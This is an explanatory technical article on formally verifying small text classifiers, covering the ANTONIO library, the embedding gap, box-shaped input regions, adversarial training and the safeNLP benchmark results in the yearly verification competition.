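# Verifying language classifiers: the ANTONIO tool and the NLP verification work of the Lab for AI and Verification

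## Why proofs about image classifiers do not carry over to text

Neural network verification is the search for mathematical proofs about how a neural network behaves. Such a proof covers every input in a region, usually infinitely many, while a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. The field developed mostly through work on image classifiers. A group around Marco Casadio and Ekaterina Komendantskaya at Heriot-Watt University's Lab for AI and Verification (LAIV) in Edinburgh has tried to extend its methods to text classifiers.

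Most of that effort is in two papers. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presented a software library that turns a set of sentences into problems for a verification program. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) widened this into a general methodology and proposed ways to measure how well a proof about numbers carries over to actual sentences (NLP is natural language processing). A journal version followed in April 2025.

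### The verification problem

A classifier network N takes a list of m numbers, which is a point in m-dimensional space, and computes a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its output. Now pick a region S of that space and a class c. The verification problem is to prove that N assigns c to every point of S:

$N_c(x) > N_j(x)$ for every $x \in S$ and every other class $j$.

A point where this fails is a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the claim. S contains infinitely many points, so no program can test them all.

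The usual region S is the epsilon-cube, the set of all points x with $|x_i - v_i| \le \varepsilon$ in every coordinate i, where v is a known input and ε is a small number. In the methodology paper, Casadio and colleagues draw one such region per sentence in the dataset and run a verifier on each. Verifiability is the percentage of regions for which the verifier finds a proof.

Verifiers are either complete or incomplete. A complete verifier can in principle settle every verification problem. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit is linear on either side of zero. A complete verifier can split the problem into cases, one for each combination of positive and negative inputs to the units, and solve each case exactly. A layer of 128 units allows up to 2^128 cases, so the method works in practice only because good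 bounds rule most of them out early.

An incomplete verifier tracks ranges instead of splitting cases. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest value each unit can take, layer by layer. This is fast but imprecise. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0, because it treats the two x's as independent. Such errors grow with depth. The proof is valid if the final ranges still separate the classes. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and the network may or may not be robust. Casadio and colleagues use a complete verifier, Marabou, and an incomplete one, ERAN, whose bounds are much tighter than plain intervals.

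### What a small cube contains

The epsilon-cube makes good sense for images. If each pixel in a 28-by-28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, the cube contains up to 3^784 pictures. All of them are valid images, and to a human eye they all show the same digit. A proof about that cube covers a vast number of pictures that nobody tested.

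Text has no pixel values that can be changed slightly, so an embedding must turn a sentence into a list of numbers before a network can classify it. ANTONIO uses Sentence-BERT, a neural network that produces 384 numbers per sentence and tends to place sentences of similar meaning near each other. A verifier can check an epsilon-cube around the embedding of "Are you a robot?" using the same mathematics as for an image. But sentences are discrete, so their embeddings are scattered points, and almost none of the space between them corresponds to any sentence.

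A small cube may contain only one sentence, the one at its centre. A proof about the cube then establishes only how the network classifies that sentence, which running the network once would have shown. In 2023, Casadio and colleagues rightly called this outcome "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Enlarging the cube does not easily solve the problem, because a large enough cube will include points that the network assigns to the other class, and it is then false that the whole cube belongs to one class.

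The authors call the underlying problem the embedding gap, a term they use in two senses. In the mathematical sense, the embedding has no inverse, because most points in the space do not correspond to any sentence. As a result, nobody can list the sentences that a verified region covers.

The other sense is linguistic. An embedding may put sentences with different meanings close together. The methodology paper gives the example of "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which a language model rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Only the original asks whether the other party is human. If both sentences are in the same region, a successful proof guarantees that the network misclassifies the rephrased one.

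### The two datasets

Earlier work on text verification relied heavily on film reviews, where a misclassification harms nobody. Casadio and colleagues found only one earlier study that used safety-critical text, a set of toxic comments. They chose two datasets where mistakes matter more.

The R-U-A-Robot (RUAR) dataset contains 6,800 English sentences related to the question "Are you a robot?". In 2,720 of them, a chatbot should respond that it is a machine. A further 3,400 are about something else, and 680 are ambiguous. The ambiguous sentences are merged into the positive class, which gives 3,400 on each side, on the reasoning that it is safer for a chatbot to admit to being a machine even when nobody quite asked, since this does little damage.

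The researchers have a legal motive for verifying language classifiers. In 2023 they could cite proposed laws that would require chatbots to identify themselves when asked. By 2026, their benchmark's description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), cited recent EU legislation as requiring it. The ANTONIO paper takes such a duty to mean 100% accuracy in recognising the question, but a two-layer network trained on RUAR averages 93%. Verification can guarantee that a whole region around a correctly classified sentence gets the same class, but it does not correct the sentences the network gets wrong.

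The second dataset, Medical, has 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 are medical and 1,500 are not. Its makers collected questions from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs, and experts and crowd workers graded the medical ones by risk. A chatbot could give harmful advice while sounding like an expert, for instance on whether it is safe to take painkillers with wine, so an operator may prefer that the system recognise such a question and decline to answer.

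### Other routes to a guarantee

LAIV was not first to attempt proofs about text, and some of the earlier methods have strengths that its own approach lacks.

In 2019 two teams, Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, applied interval bounds to word substitutions. They list the allowed replacements for each word, look up the vector of each replacement, and draw a box around those vectors. They then propagate these bounds through the network. The box contains every combination of replacements, so one proof covers all of the roughly 60 million variants of a ten-word sentence with five alternatives per word. The word vectors come from GloVe, a fixed lookup table, so no large network sits outside the proof.

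Swapping words relies on a narrow idea of what counts as the same sentence, because it keeps the length and order fixed and so leaves out most of the ways people rephrase a question. Swaps can also change the right answer. For example, when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, replacing "good" with "best" may flip the label. The networks were small (around 100,000 parameters), and both teams had to train them specially so that the crude bounds would succeed. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) addresses the restriction to fixed lengths with a method for arbitrary changes to the input, built on the equivalence in its title.

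A second line of work verifies transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. These are harder to verify than ReLU networks because their self-attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The product of two variables is a curved surface, which cannot be split into a few linear cases. In 2020, Shi and colleagues instead bounded the surface above and below with planes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) analyses this method in detail. If both factors range from −1 to 1, the upper plane is $x - y + 1$. It never falls below the true product, as a proof requires, but at x = 1, y = −1 it reaches 3 while the product is −1. Such gaps accumulate over layers, and Shi and colleagues stopped at three layers.

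*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes, which are sets that track which quantities depend on the same input. This avoids some of the x − x kind of error. Both methods handled models of around a million parameters. Both proved robustness inside small balls around word vectors, so the emptiness problem applies to them too.

Randomised smoothing scales much further. It runs the classifier on thousands of randomly altered copies of an input, takes a vote, and derives a statistical guarantee for the voting system. Because it only has to run the network, it has been used on models with 100 million to a billion parameters. The guarantee covers the voting system rather than the original network, and it has a small chance of being false. In the methodology paper, Casadio and colleagues put that chance at typically 0.01%, but their table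 of smoothing methods lists permitted error rates of 0.001 to 0.05, which would be 0.1% to 5%.

The researchers leave out smoothing because their work is about deterministic proofs. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but a less convincing reason for a chatbot operator to avoid smoothing. If the classifier already gets 7% of sentences wrong, a certificate that fails one time in a thousand is hardly the main problem, though the 5,000 to 30,000 runs needed for each certificate might be.

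### Leaving the embedding model out of the proof

The text classifiers LAIV studies consist of an embedding model, which turns a sentence into numbers, and a small network, which then assigns the class. Casadio and colleagues verify only the small network.

In 2023, LAIV separated the embedding model from the classifier to be verified because language models were too large for verifiers. The base version of BERT has about 110 million parameters and GPT-3 about 175 billion, while the best verifier of the day could handle a few hundred thousand nodes, according to the ANTONIO paper. The classifiers in safeNLP, the benchmark that LAIV contributed to the yearly verification competition, have only 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and roughly 4,000 parameters. Working with sentence embeddings also puts typos, dropped words and full rephrasings in one space, because an embedding has the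 same number of coordinates whatever the sentence's length. Users can also change the embedding model or the verifier without changing the rest.

The objection is that the guarantee becomes conditional. The classifier gives a sentence the right class if the embedding model places it inside the verified region, but the proof does not limit where the model will place a sentence that nobody has embedded yet. One typo might move it outside the region. The researchers embed a large number of typos and count how many stay inside, but that is testing, which the proof was supposed to improve on. The word-substitution methods do not have this gap.

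Parameter count alone is no longer a good reason for accepting it. The 2026 competition included VGGNet-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, which is larger than base BERT, though some of its problems let only a single pixel vary. Attention seems to be a bigger obstacle than size. The vision transformers in the competition's ViT benchmark have just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their proposers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads because the full designs were too hard to verify.

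Liu and colleagues tune the angle of the bounding planes by gradient descent and, on six-layer models, certify regions up to 3.6 times as wide as the earlier method could. They change one word at a time, and they still describe transformer verification as being "at a very early stage". *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes more precise bounds for the same products. Omri Isac, who co-wrote both LAIV papers, is also a co-author of this one.

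*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the 2023 argument. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report certifying next-word predictions of GPT-2 small from input vectors to output. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, which puts it in the same size class as BERT, and the ANTONIO paper had described models of that size as too large to verify. The top prediction provably ranked above the rest of the model's top 20 candidates in 45 of 50 cases, and above the rest of the full vocabulary in 20 of 50.

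Two details limit what this means for LAIV. The regions extend only 3 to 7% of the way to the nearest text with one token (a word or piece of a word) replaced, so they contain no other text. This is the same problem as with the useless cube, at a larger scale. The calculation also estimates one error term by sampling 30 points in the region and adding a safety margin. The paper has a formula that avoids sampling, but it is far looser and these results do not use it. A search for counterexamples in 450 checks found none, which is reassuring but not a proof by strict standards. The paper also builds much wider regions from five paraphrases of a sentence, but it uses them to study attention patterns in the first layer of a tiny model, not to certify a classification.

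Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use regions that come closer to containing real language. They enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms, much as the 2019 methods did. They found that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model" with regions this wide, and they worked on one layer at a time.

LAIV's decision therefore still looks reasonable in late 2026, but for a different reason. Size alone no longer rules out verifying the embedding model, but nobody in this group of papers has propagated a region wide enough to contain a paraphrase through an entire pre-trained transformer. A better verifier may not be enough, either. Ladner and Althoff report that GPT-2 changes its next-word prediction for 21% of paraphrases that replace a single word with a synonym. GPT-2 is not a sentence embedder, so the figure does not transfer directly. But wherever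 a model's output does change like that, no verifier can prove the robustness claim, because it is false.

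## How ANTONIO turns sentences into a verification benchmark

The 2019 word-substitution methods built their way of drawing regions into the verification algorithm, which made it hard to tell whether a good result came from a better verifier or an easier region. ANTONIO splits the work into six parts: a dataset, a way of altering its sentences, an embedding, a way of drawing regions, a training method and a verifier. Each part passes plain data to the next, such as sentences, lists of numbers or a trained network, so a user can replace one part and keep the code for the rest.

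Each part can be replaced without rewriting the code for the others, but the change can affect later steps. For example, a new embedding moves every point, so ANTONIO has to redraw the regions and retrain the classifier. The verifier is the easiest part to replace because it is the last step.

### From one sentence to seven

One of the positive sentences in RUAR is "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?". ANTONIO can alter it at the level of characters, words or the whole sentence. The word-level rules imitate everyday slips, and each one makes its change at a random place:

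| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete a word | Can u tell if you are a chatbot? |
| Repeat a word | Can can u tell me if you are a chatbot? |
| Negate a verb | Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot? |
| Switch singular and plural | Can u tell me if you is a chatbot? |
| Reorder neighbouring words | Can u tell me if you are chatbot a? |
| Change the tense | Can u tell me if you were a chatbot? |

ANTONIO assumes that all six results still ask the same question.

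The character-level rules insert, delete, swap or repeat a letter, or replace it with its neighbour on the keyboard. They apply only to words of three or more letters and don't change the first or last letter, so "robot" can become "ronot" or "rboot" but never "obot". To rewrite whole sentences, Casadio and colleagues first used Polyjuice, a model built on GPT-2. They later switched to Vicuna, an open chatbot, which they asked to rephrase each sentence five times.

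Sentence-BERT then turns each of the seven sentences into 384 numbers, more than the verifiers can comfortably handle. ANTONIO therefore applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embedded sentences differ most and keeps only their coordinates along those directions. The classifiers in the methodology paper take 30 numbers. With fewer inputs, training and verification run faster and an incomplete verifier accumulates less error. However, PCA gives the same numbers to two sentences that differ only in the discarded directions, so no later step can distinguish them. This seems to do little harm on RUAR, where the basic classifier still labels 93.6% of test sentences correctly.

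### Seven points, one box

ANTONIO now draws a hyper-rectangle around the seven points. In each dimension j, it takes the lowest and highest value among them:

$a_j = \min_i x^{(i)}_j, \qquad b_j = \max_i x^{(i)}_j$

The box contains every point x with $a_j \le x_j \le b_j$ in every dimension j. Repeating this for the other 3,399 positive sentences gives 3,400 boxes. An epsilon-cube is a box with equal sides, centred on a single sentence.

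A two-dimensional example shows the weakness of boxes. Suppose three variants of a sentence land at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.6). The first coordinate runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and the second from 0.5 to 0.9, so the box has an area of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The triangle with the three variants as its corners has an area of 0.075, so more than half of the box lies outside it, including the box's corner at (0.6, 0.9). If the network misclassifies that corner, the proof fails, even if the network classifies every point in the triangle correctly.

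The triangle is the convex hull of the three points, meaning the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between any two of its points. Casadio and colleagues regard the hull as the ideal shape and the box as a substitute that is practical to compute. The number of steps needed to compute a hull grows as $p^{m/2}$ for p points in m dimensions. For all 3,400 positive RUAR sentences in 30 dimensions, that is 3,400 to the 15th power, or about 10^53 steps. The box requires only the minimum and maximum in each dimension, which take negligible time to find by comparison.

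This argument is much weaker for one sentence and its six variants. Every point in their hull is a weighted average of seven known points, which is easy to write down. The main problem with such a hull is that it is flat. Three points in ordinary space form a triangle, which has no volume, and seven points in 30 dimensions span at most six of them, so the embedding of a new typo would almost never fall exactly inside. For sets this small, the box's extra room seems to be what makes it useful rather than a defect, since it leaves space for sentences that nobody generated.

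### Keeping the wrong sentences out

ANTONIO can also draw one box around a whole class. Such a box is large and usually contains sentences of the other class, in which case a proof about it would be impossible or wrong. The library has three ways to address this.

The first is shrinking. For each unwanted sentence in the box, the algorithm finds the nearer side in every dimension and counts how many wanted sentences the box would lose if that side moved just past the unwanted one. It then makes the move that loses the fewest. Suppose an unwanted sentence is at (0.35, 0.8) in the example above. Moving the left side past it would lose two of the three points, and lowering the top would lose one, so the algorithm lowers the top.

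Casadio and colleagues set the gap between the box's new side and the unwanted sentence at e^−100. That is far below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, so in practice the sentence may lie exactly on that side. A bigger problem, which they acknowledge, is that close variants of the sentence can remain inside the box. If the network classifies those variants correctly, it is impossible to prove that the network assigns the whole box to the other class.

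The second remedy is clustering, in which the k-means algorithm groups nearby sentences and ANTONIO draws a separate box around each group. With 250 groups, the boxes on RUAR have an average volume of 6.4 × 10^−22, compared with 7.6 × 10^−11 for the single shrunken box. Clustering does not guarantee that the boxes are clean, so the researchers combine it with shrinking.

The third remedy is rotation. Imagine points at (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9). They lie on a diagonal line, but the box around them has an area of 0.64. After a turn of 45 degrees the line runs along one axis and the box has no area at all. To find the right turn in many dimensions, ANTONIO puts the embedded sentences in the rows of a matrix X and computes its singular value decomposition, $X = U \Sigma V^*$. The columns of V are the directions in which the data spread most, and multiplying by V lines those directions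 up with the axes:

$X_{rot} = X V$

This rotates the data and leaves the boxes parallel to the axes, which is the form verifiers take as input. The classifier has to work on rotated inputs too.

It is unclear how much rotation adds. PCA also aligns the data with its directions of greatest spread, so the two steps largely duplicate each other. Casadio and colleagues call the rotation effective, but their comparison includes no unrotated boxes, so it can't show whether rotation helps.

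### Training on the worst points in a box

ANTONIO offers three ways to train the classifier. Basic training uses the original sentences, and data augmentation adds the altered ones. Adversarial training searches each region for points that the current network gets wrong and trains on those as well.

The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct class y. Starting from an embedded sentence, PGD repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the loss:

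$x(t+1) = \mathrm{proj}_H\big[\,x(t) + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x(t)} L(x(t), y))\,\big]$

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each coordinate. PGD uses only its sign, so each coordinate goes up or down by a fixed step γ. The projection then moves any point that has left the region H back into it. If H is a box, a coordinate below $a_j$ becomes $a_j$, and one above $b_j$ becomes $b_j$.

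Standard PGD searches an epsilon-cube with the same step size in every dimension, which doesn't suit a long, thin box. If a box is 0.4 wide in one dimension and 0.02 in another, a step of 0.05 is sensible in the first but larger than the box's whole width in the second. Casadio and colleagues therefore make γ a list with one step size per dimension and multiply it by the signs of the gradient, coordinate by coordinate. If each step were a tenth of the box's width, the search would move by 0.04 in the first dimension and 0.002 in the second.

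In each pass through the data, ANTONIO adds the loss at these points to the ordinary training loss. Most of the points correspond to no sentence, but ANTONIO trains on them because the verifier will also check the parts of the box that contain no sentences.

### What the verifier receives

ANTONIO saves each network in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and each box in VNN-LIB, a standard language for verification problems. Any tool that reads both formats can then do the verification.

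A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet. For a 30-dimensional box, it needs 60 inequalities for the sides and one for the output, which requires the negative class to score at least as high as the positive class. The verifier proves the property by showing that no point satisfies all 61 inequalities, and refutes it by finding a point that does.

The network stays in its own file, which lets a tool check the same file that an operator will deploy, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. They also list serious flaws in the first version of the language. It had no formal grammar, and developers ended up supporting incompatible variants. It also gave users no way to specify what kind of numbers a verifier should assume. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers run networks with rounded ones, so a proof about the exact network does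 not strictly cover the one that runs. Version 2.0 adds a grammar and explicit number types. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track, including LAIV's, had a version in the new language by the 2026 competition.

### The same boxes, different verifiers

Once the boxes and networks are fixed, differences in the results can come only from the verifiers, and they can be large. In 2023, Casadio and colleagues gave Marabou and ERAN the same word-level boxes and the same network, trained on those boxes. Marabou proved the property for 45.12% of the 3,400 boxes and ERAN for 10.75%. ERAN therefore failed to prove the property for more than 1,100 boxes where it was true, so using ERAN alone would have made the network look far worse.

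The choice of verifier can change which network looks better. With ERAN, a network trained on epsilon-cubes scored 4.18% on character-level boxes, slightly above the 4.05% for one trained on word-level boxes. With Marabou, the network trained on word-level boxes did better, scoring 25.82% against 21.99%.

The methodology paper adds two tools, alpha-beta-CROWN and CORA, to the comparison, using boxes around Polyjuice rephrasings from the Medical dataset. Alpha-beta-CROWN combines fast bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. CORA is an incomplete verifier that also accepts zonotopes as input regions.

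| Verifier | Region | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Box | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73% |
| CORA | Box | 29.10% |

These figures contradict the paper's review of earlier work, where Casadio and colleagues write that Marabou achieves higher verifiability than alpha-beta-CROWN and credit the precision of its algorithm. In the table, alpha-beta-CROWN is ahead by six percentage points, or about 60 boxes, and the table is the better evidence. Precision is also an unlikely explanation, because two complete verifiers should agree on every box given unlimited time. The gap probably reflects how many cases each one could finish.

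CORA's two results come from the same verifier applied to different regions. A zonotope can have slanted sides, so it can fit the points more tightly and leave out some of the empty corners. This makes the proof easier, but it also changes which points the proof covers. The researchers expect that Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN would also do better with zonotopes, which neither supports in practice. They may well be right, though part of the gain would come from proving something easier.

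### safeNLP

ANTONIO's developers hoped to get language problems into the yearly competition, VNN-COMP, where most problems involved images or control systems. The safeNLP benchmark joined the competition in 2024 and was still in the main track in 2026.

The benchmark has two small classifiers, one for RUAR and one for Medical, which LAIV trained with its modified PGD. Each problem has a box that encloses the 30-dimensional embeddings of a positive sentence's variants, including typos, word changes and Vicuna rephrasings. The verifier must prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the positive class. The benchmark has 1,080 of these problems, chosen at random, with a limit of 20 seconds each. The limits total six hours, the most the competition allows for one benchmark.

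As with the ambiguous RUAR sentences, LAIV takes the cautious approach, so all the boxes belong to the positive class. This is reasonable for a safety filter, but a network that labelled everything positive would satisfy all 1,080 properties. safeNLP is a test for verifiers and is not enough on its own to rank classifiers.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for giving up, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The table combines results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) with those from Ladner and colleagues a year later. The last number in each cell is the number of problems for which the tool gave no accepted answer.

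| Verifier | 2025: proved / refuted / neither | 2026: proved / refuted / neither |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 433 / 647 / 0 | 418 / 662 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | did not take part | 418 / 662 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 425 / 645 / 10 | 390 / 573 / 117 |
| PyRAT | 331 / 647 / 102 | 387 / 660 / 33 |
| nnenum | 340 / 636 / 104 | 262 / 579 / 239 |

The yearly totals differ slightly, presumably because of a new random selection of boxes.

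safeNLP no longer separates the top verifiers. alpha-beta-CROWN solved every problem in both years, and Vibecheck, a newcomer, did so in 2026. Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI model write the code. PyRAT cut its unsolved problems by two thirds, possibly because it moved to a machine with a graphics processor.

The benchmark is still informative about lower-ranked tools. In 2026, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs, evidently because finding one bad point is much easier than proving that there are none.

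Some of the lower scores have more to do with rounding than with verification. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties in 2026, which pushed its safeNLP score below zero. These were probably for counterexamples that the organisers' stricter new check rejected, rather than for false proofs, because its accepted counterexamples and penalties add up to 659, almost the total number of false properties.

In a case from the 2025 results that was certainly worse, SobolBox reported 795 accepted proofs, although alpha-beta-CROWN had refuted all but 433 of the properties, so at least 362 of those proofs were wrong. Under the strict rule for checking counterexamples, the organisers penalised only 21 answers. When they allowed an error of one millionth in the network's output, the number rose to 403. Apparently many of the counterexamples are almost exactly on the border between the two classes, where rounding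 determines which score is higher.

Alpha-beta-CROWN settles every problem, so the share of boxes that can be proved now depends on LAIV's networks and regions, not on the verifier. About 39 to 40% of the properties are true. Each of the other boxes contains at least one point, usually not corresponding to a sentence, that the network misclassifies or that lies on the decision boundary. Only different regions or different training can raise the share of true properties.

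## Which regions can be proved, and how many new sentences they contain

In the methodology paper, Casadio and colleagues tested which regions and which kinds of training give the best results. Their baseline classifier takes the 30 numbers left after PCA and has two layers, one of 128 units and one of 2 (one unit per class). They trained it five times without robustness training. On average it correctly classified 93.57% of the RUAR test sentences and 94.49% of the Medical ones.

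All the regions surround positive training sentences, 3,400 for RUAR and 989 for Medical. The negative class is everything else, so its sentences share no meaning that a region could capture.

### Counting new sentences

Verifiability alone is a poor guide, because the easiest regions to prove are those that contain almost nothing. Casadio and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, generalisability. For a set V of embedded new sentences and a set of regions $S_1, \dots, S_l$, it is

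$G = \dfrac{|V \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|V|}$

This is the share of new sentences that fall inside at least one region. A new sentence counts even if it falls outside the region around its own original but inside a different one. The formula doesn't involve a network or a verifier.

The researchers produced the new sentences by altering the positive training sentences again. They used 11 kinds of typos and word changes for RUAR, and the same 11 plus Polyjuice rephrasings for Medical, and applied each kind four times at random places. This should give 149,600 sentences for RUAR, and the actual set has 144,500. It should give 47,472 for Medical, but the actual set has only 11,209, so its mix of alterations is unclear. The list for Medical also includes negation, although the researchers write elsewhere that they left it out because it can change the correct label ("no pain when straightening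 knee").

### The trade-off

A cube with ε = 0.05 is 0.1 wide in every dimension, so its volume in 30 dimensions is 0.1^30, or 10^−30. A cube with ε = 0.005 is 0.01 wide and has a volume of 10^−60. Volumes this small are hard to interpret. Widths are often a better guide, because making a box 20% wider in every dimension multiplies its volume by 237.

These are the results for the baseline network on RUAR. A dash means that the researchers report no figure.

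| Regions | Average volume | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10^−60 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10^−30 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Word-level boxes | 1.28 × 10^−30 | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| One large shrunken box | 7.55 × 10^−11 | 0.00% | – | 50.91% |

No verifier can prove a region around a sentence that the network gets wrong, and the baseline recognises 91.29% of the positive test sentences. If it does about as well on the training sentences, ERAN proved nearly all of the smallest cubes that could be proved. But these cubes contain only 2,821 of the 144,500 new sentences. On Medical, ERAN proved 97.86% of the smallest cubes, but they contain only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences, so nearly all of those proofs cover a single known sentence and otherwise empty space.

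By contrast, the property is almost certainly false for the large box, since one misclassified sentence inside the box would refute it and the baseline gets about 6% of its training sentences wrong. The large box has about 2 × 10^16 times the volume of all the word-level boxes together, but it contains only three percentage points more of the new sentences. The shrinking step, which also cuts off positive sentences, is probably the reason.

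Clustering doesn't solve the problem. With 50 to 250 clusters, ERAN proved at most 1.33% of the boxes on RUAR and 4.08% on Medical.

Two figures in the paper's prose are higher than those in its tables. The text reports up to 99.60% verifiability for the smallest cubes, but that result is for a network with extra training. It also reports up to 48% generalisability for the larger cubes, but the table lists 38.47%.

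### Boxes drawn from altered sentences

The fairest comparison is between the larger cubes and the word-level boxes, because their average volumes are about the same. Casadio and colleagues call the cubes geometric subspaces, because drawing them takes no knowledge of language, and the boxes semantic subspaces, because their shape comes from variants of a sentence that should keep its meaning. On RUAR, Marabou proves more than six times as many of the boxes as of the cubes, and the boxes contain 13,290 more of the new sentences.

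The Medical results are less favourable, because the boxes around Polyjuice rephrasings were much easier to prove than the cubes but contained hardly any more new sentences. Marabou proved 61.57% of these boxes and 37.96% of the cubes. Generalisability rose only from 28.49% to 28.74%, or 28 more sentences out of 11,209, even though the boxes have 200 times the volume of the cubes on average.

Why would a box be easier to prove than a cube of the same volume? The simplest case is a classifier with a single linear layer, which multiplies each coordinate $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant b, and chooses the positive class if the total is above zero. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use the fact that the lowest score anywhere in a box with lower sides $l_i$ and upper sides $u_i$ is then

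$z_{min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b$

In two dimensions, with weights of 10 and 1 and b = 0.5, a square that extends 0.05 either way from the origin in each dimension has a lowest score of −0.5 − 0.05 + 0.5 = −0.05, so the proof fails. A rectangle of the same area that extends 0.01 either way in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second has a lowest score of −0.1 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.15, so the proof succeeds. Turning the rectangle on its side reduces its lowest score to −2.01.

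So the box's shape helps only if the box is narrow in the directions that affect the score most. This would happen if typos and rephrasings mostly move a sentence in directions that barely change the trained classifier's score. LAIV's networks are not linear, but the same reasoning applies roughly within a small region.

The results for the other semantic boxes suggest that a box's shape also affects whether it can be proved. On RUAR, boxes around character-level typos have an average volume of 1.54 × 10^−30, slightly larger than that of the word-level boxes, but Marabou proves only 4.88% of them, compared with 11.69% of the word-level boxes. Boxes around sentences with a repeated letter have about an eighth of the volume of the word-level boxes, yet Marabou proves a smaller share of them (9.46%).

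Casadio and colleagues conclude that semantic boxes do better partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. This is plausible, but average volumes can't separate the two effects properly. The boxes vary in size, unlike the cubes, and volume grows so quickly with width that a few wide boxes can dominate the average while most are much smaller than a cube and therefore easier to prove. Median volumes, or a comparison of each box with a cube of the same volume, would be better evidence.

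### Training the network on the regions

Marabou proved fewer than half of the semantic boxes on RUAR with the baseline network, so the next experiments changed how the network was trained. The table gives the share of semantic boxes that Marabou proved after each kind of training. "Matching" means the same kind of alteration as in the boxes, which is word changes for RUAR and Polyjuice rephrasings for Medical.

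| Training | RUAR, word-level boxes | Medical, rephrasing boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Data augmentation with typos | 13.90% | 49.65% |
| Data augmentation with matching alterations | 11.30% | 38.22% |
| Adversarial, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 41.93% | 66.22% |
| Adversarial, character-level boxes | 41.93% | 76.58% |
| Adversarial, matching boxes | 45.12% | 82.24% |

Adding altered sentences to the training data barely improves the RUAR results and makes the Medical results much worse, even though all the added sentences are positive and should push the network towards the positive class. Data augmentation leaves out the empty space in each box, which adversarial training searches and the verifier checks.

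Adding typos to the RUAR training data raised verifiability, as measured with Marabou, by two to six percentage points for all seven kinds of semantic box. Casadio and colleagues' claim that data augmentation decreases verifiability is therefore too general. Adversarial training produced much larger gains, so their preference for it still holds.

The researchers also considered three explanations for why robust training works: that extra examples improve the network in general, that any adversarial search would be enough, or that knowledge of the semantic regions plays the key role. They report in the introduction that their experiments confirm the third.

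The RUAR results fit the second explanation better. Training on plain cubes raised verifiability on word-level boxes by 30 percentage points, and training on word-level boxes instead added only three more. About 90% of the improvement therefore required no knowledge of language beyond the original sentences, only a sensible choice of ε.

The Medical rephrasing boxes are the best evidence for the researchers' claim. Cube training added less than five points there, and training on the rephrasing boxes added a further 16. But this gap is unusually large. On the six kinds of Medical box built from typos, the cube-trained network is only two to four points behind the one trained on rephrasing boxes. When Marabou tests networks on the character-level boxes, the cube-trained network also beats the one trained on those boxes, by 79.32% to 77.59%.

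ERAN reverses the order on the rephrasing boxes, proving 59.76% of them for the cube-trained network and 57.36% for the network trained on rephrasings. Since ERAN is an incomplete verifier, its bounds may just be tighter for the cube-trained network, and Marabou's results are better evidence of which network is more robust. Even so, it is hard to call semantic knowledge the key to successful training when its advantage is three points on one dataset and depends on the verifier on the other. Later in the paper, the researchers write that there doesn't seem to be "a single winner subspace" for training.

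Training can lower precision much more than overall accuracy. The network trained on word-level boxes classified 92.37% of the RUAR test sentences correctly, about one point below the baseline, and the Medical network trained on rephrasings also lost about a point. But as in safeNLP, all the boxes are positive, so assigning more of the space to that class makes more of them provable. In a later experiment that trained on boxes around a mixture of typos, word changes and Vicuna rephrasings, the network recognised 98.63% of positive RUAR test sentences, up from 91.29%, but its precision, the share of its positive answers that were correct, fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. A chatbot using this network would miss fewer questions about whether it is a machine but raise many more false alarms.

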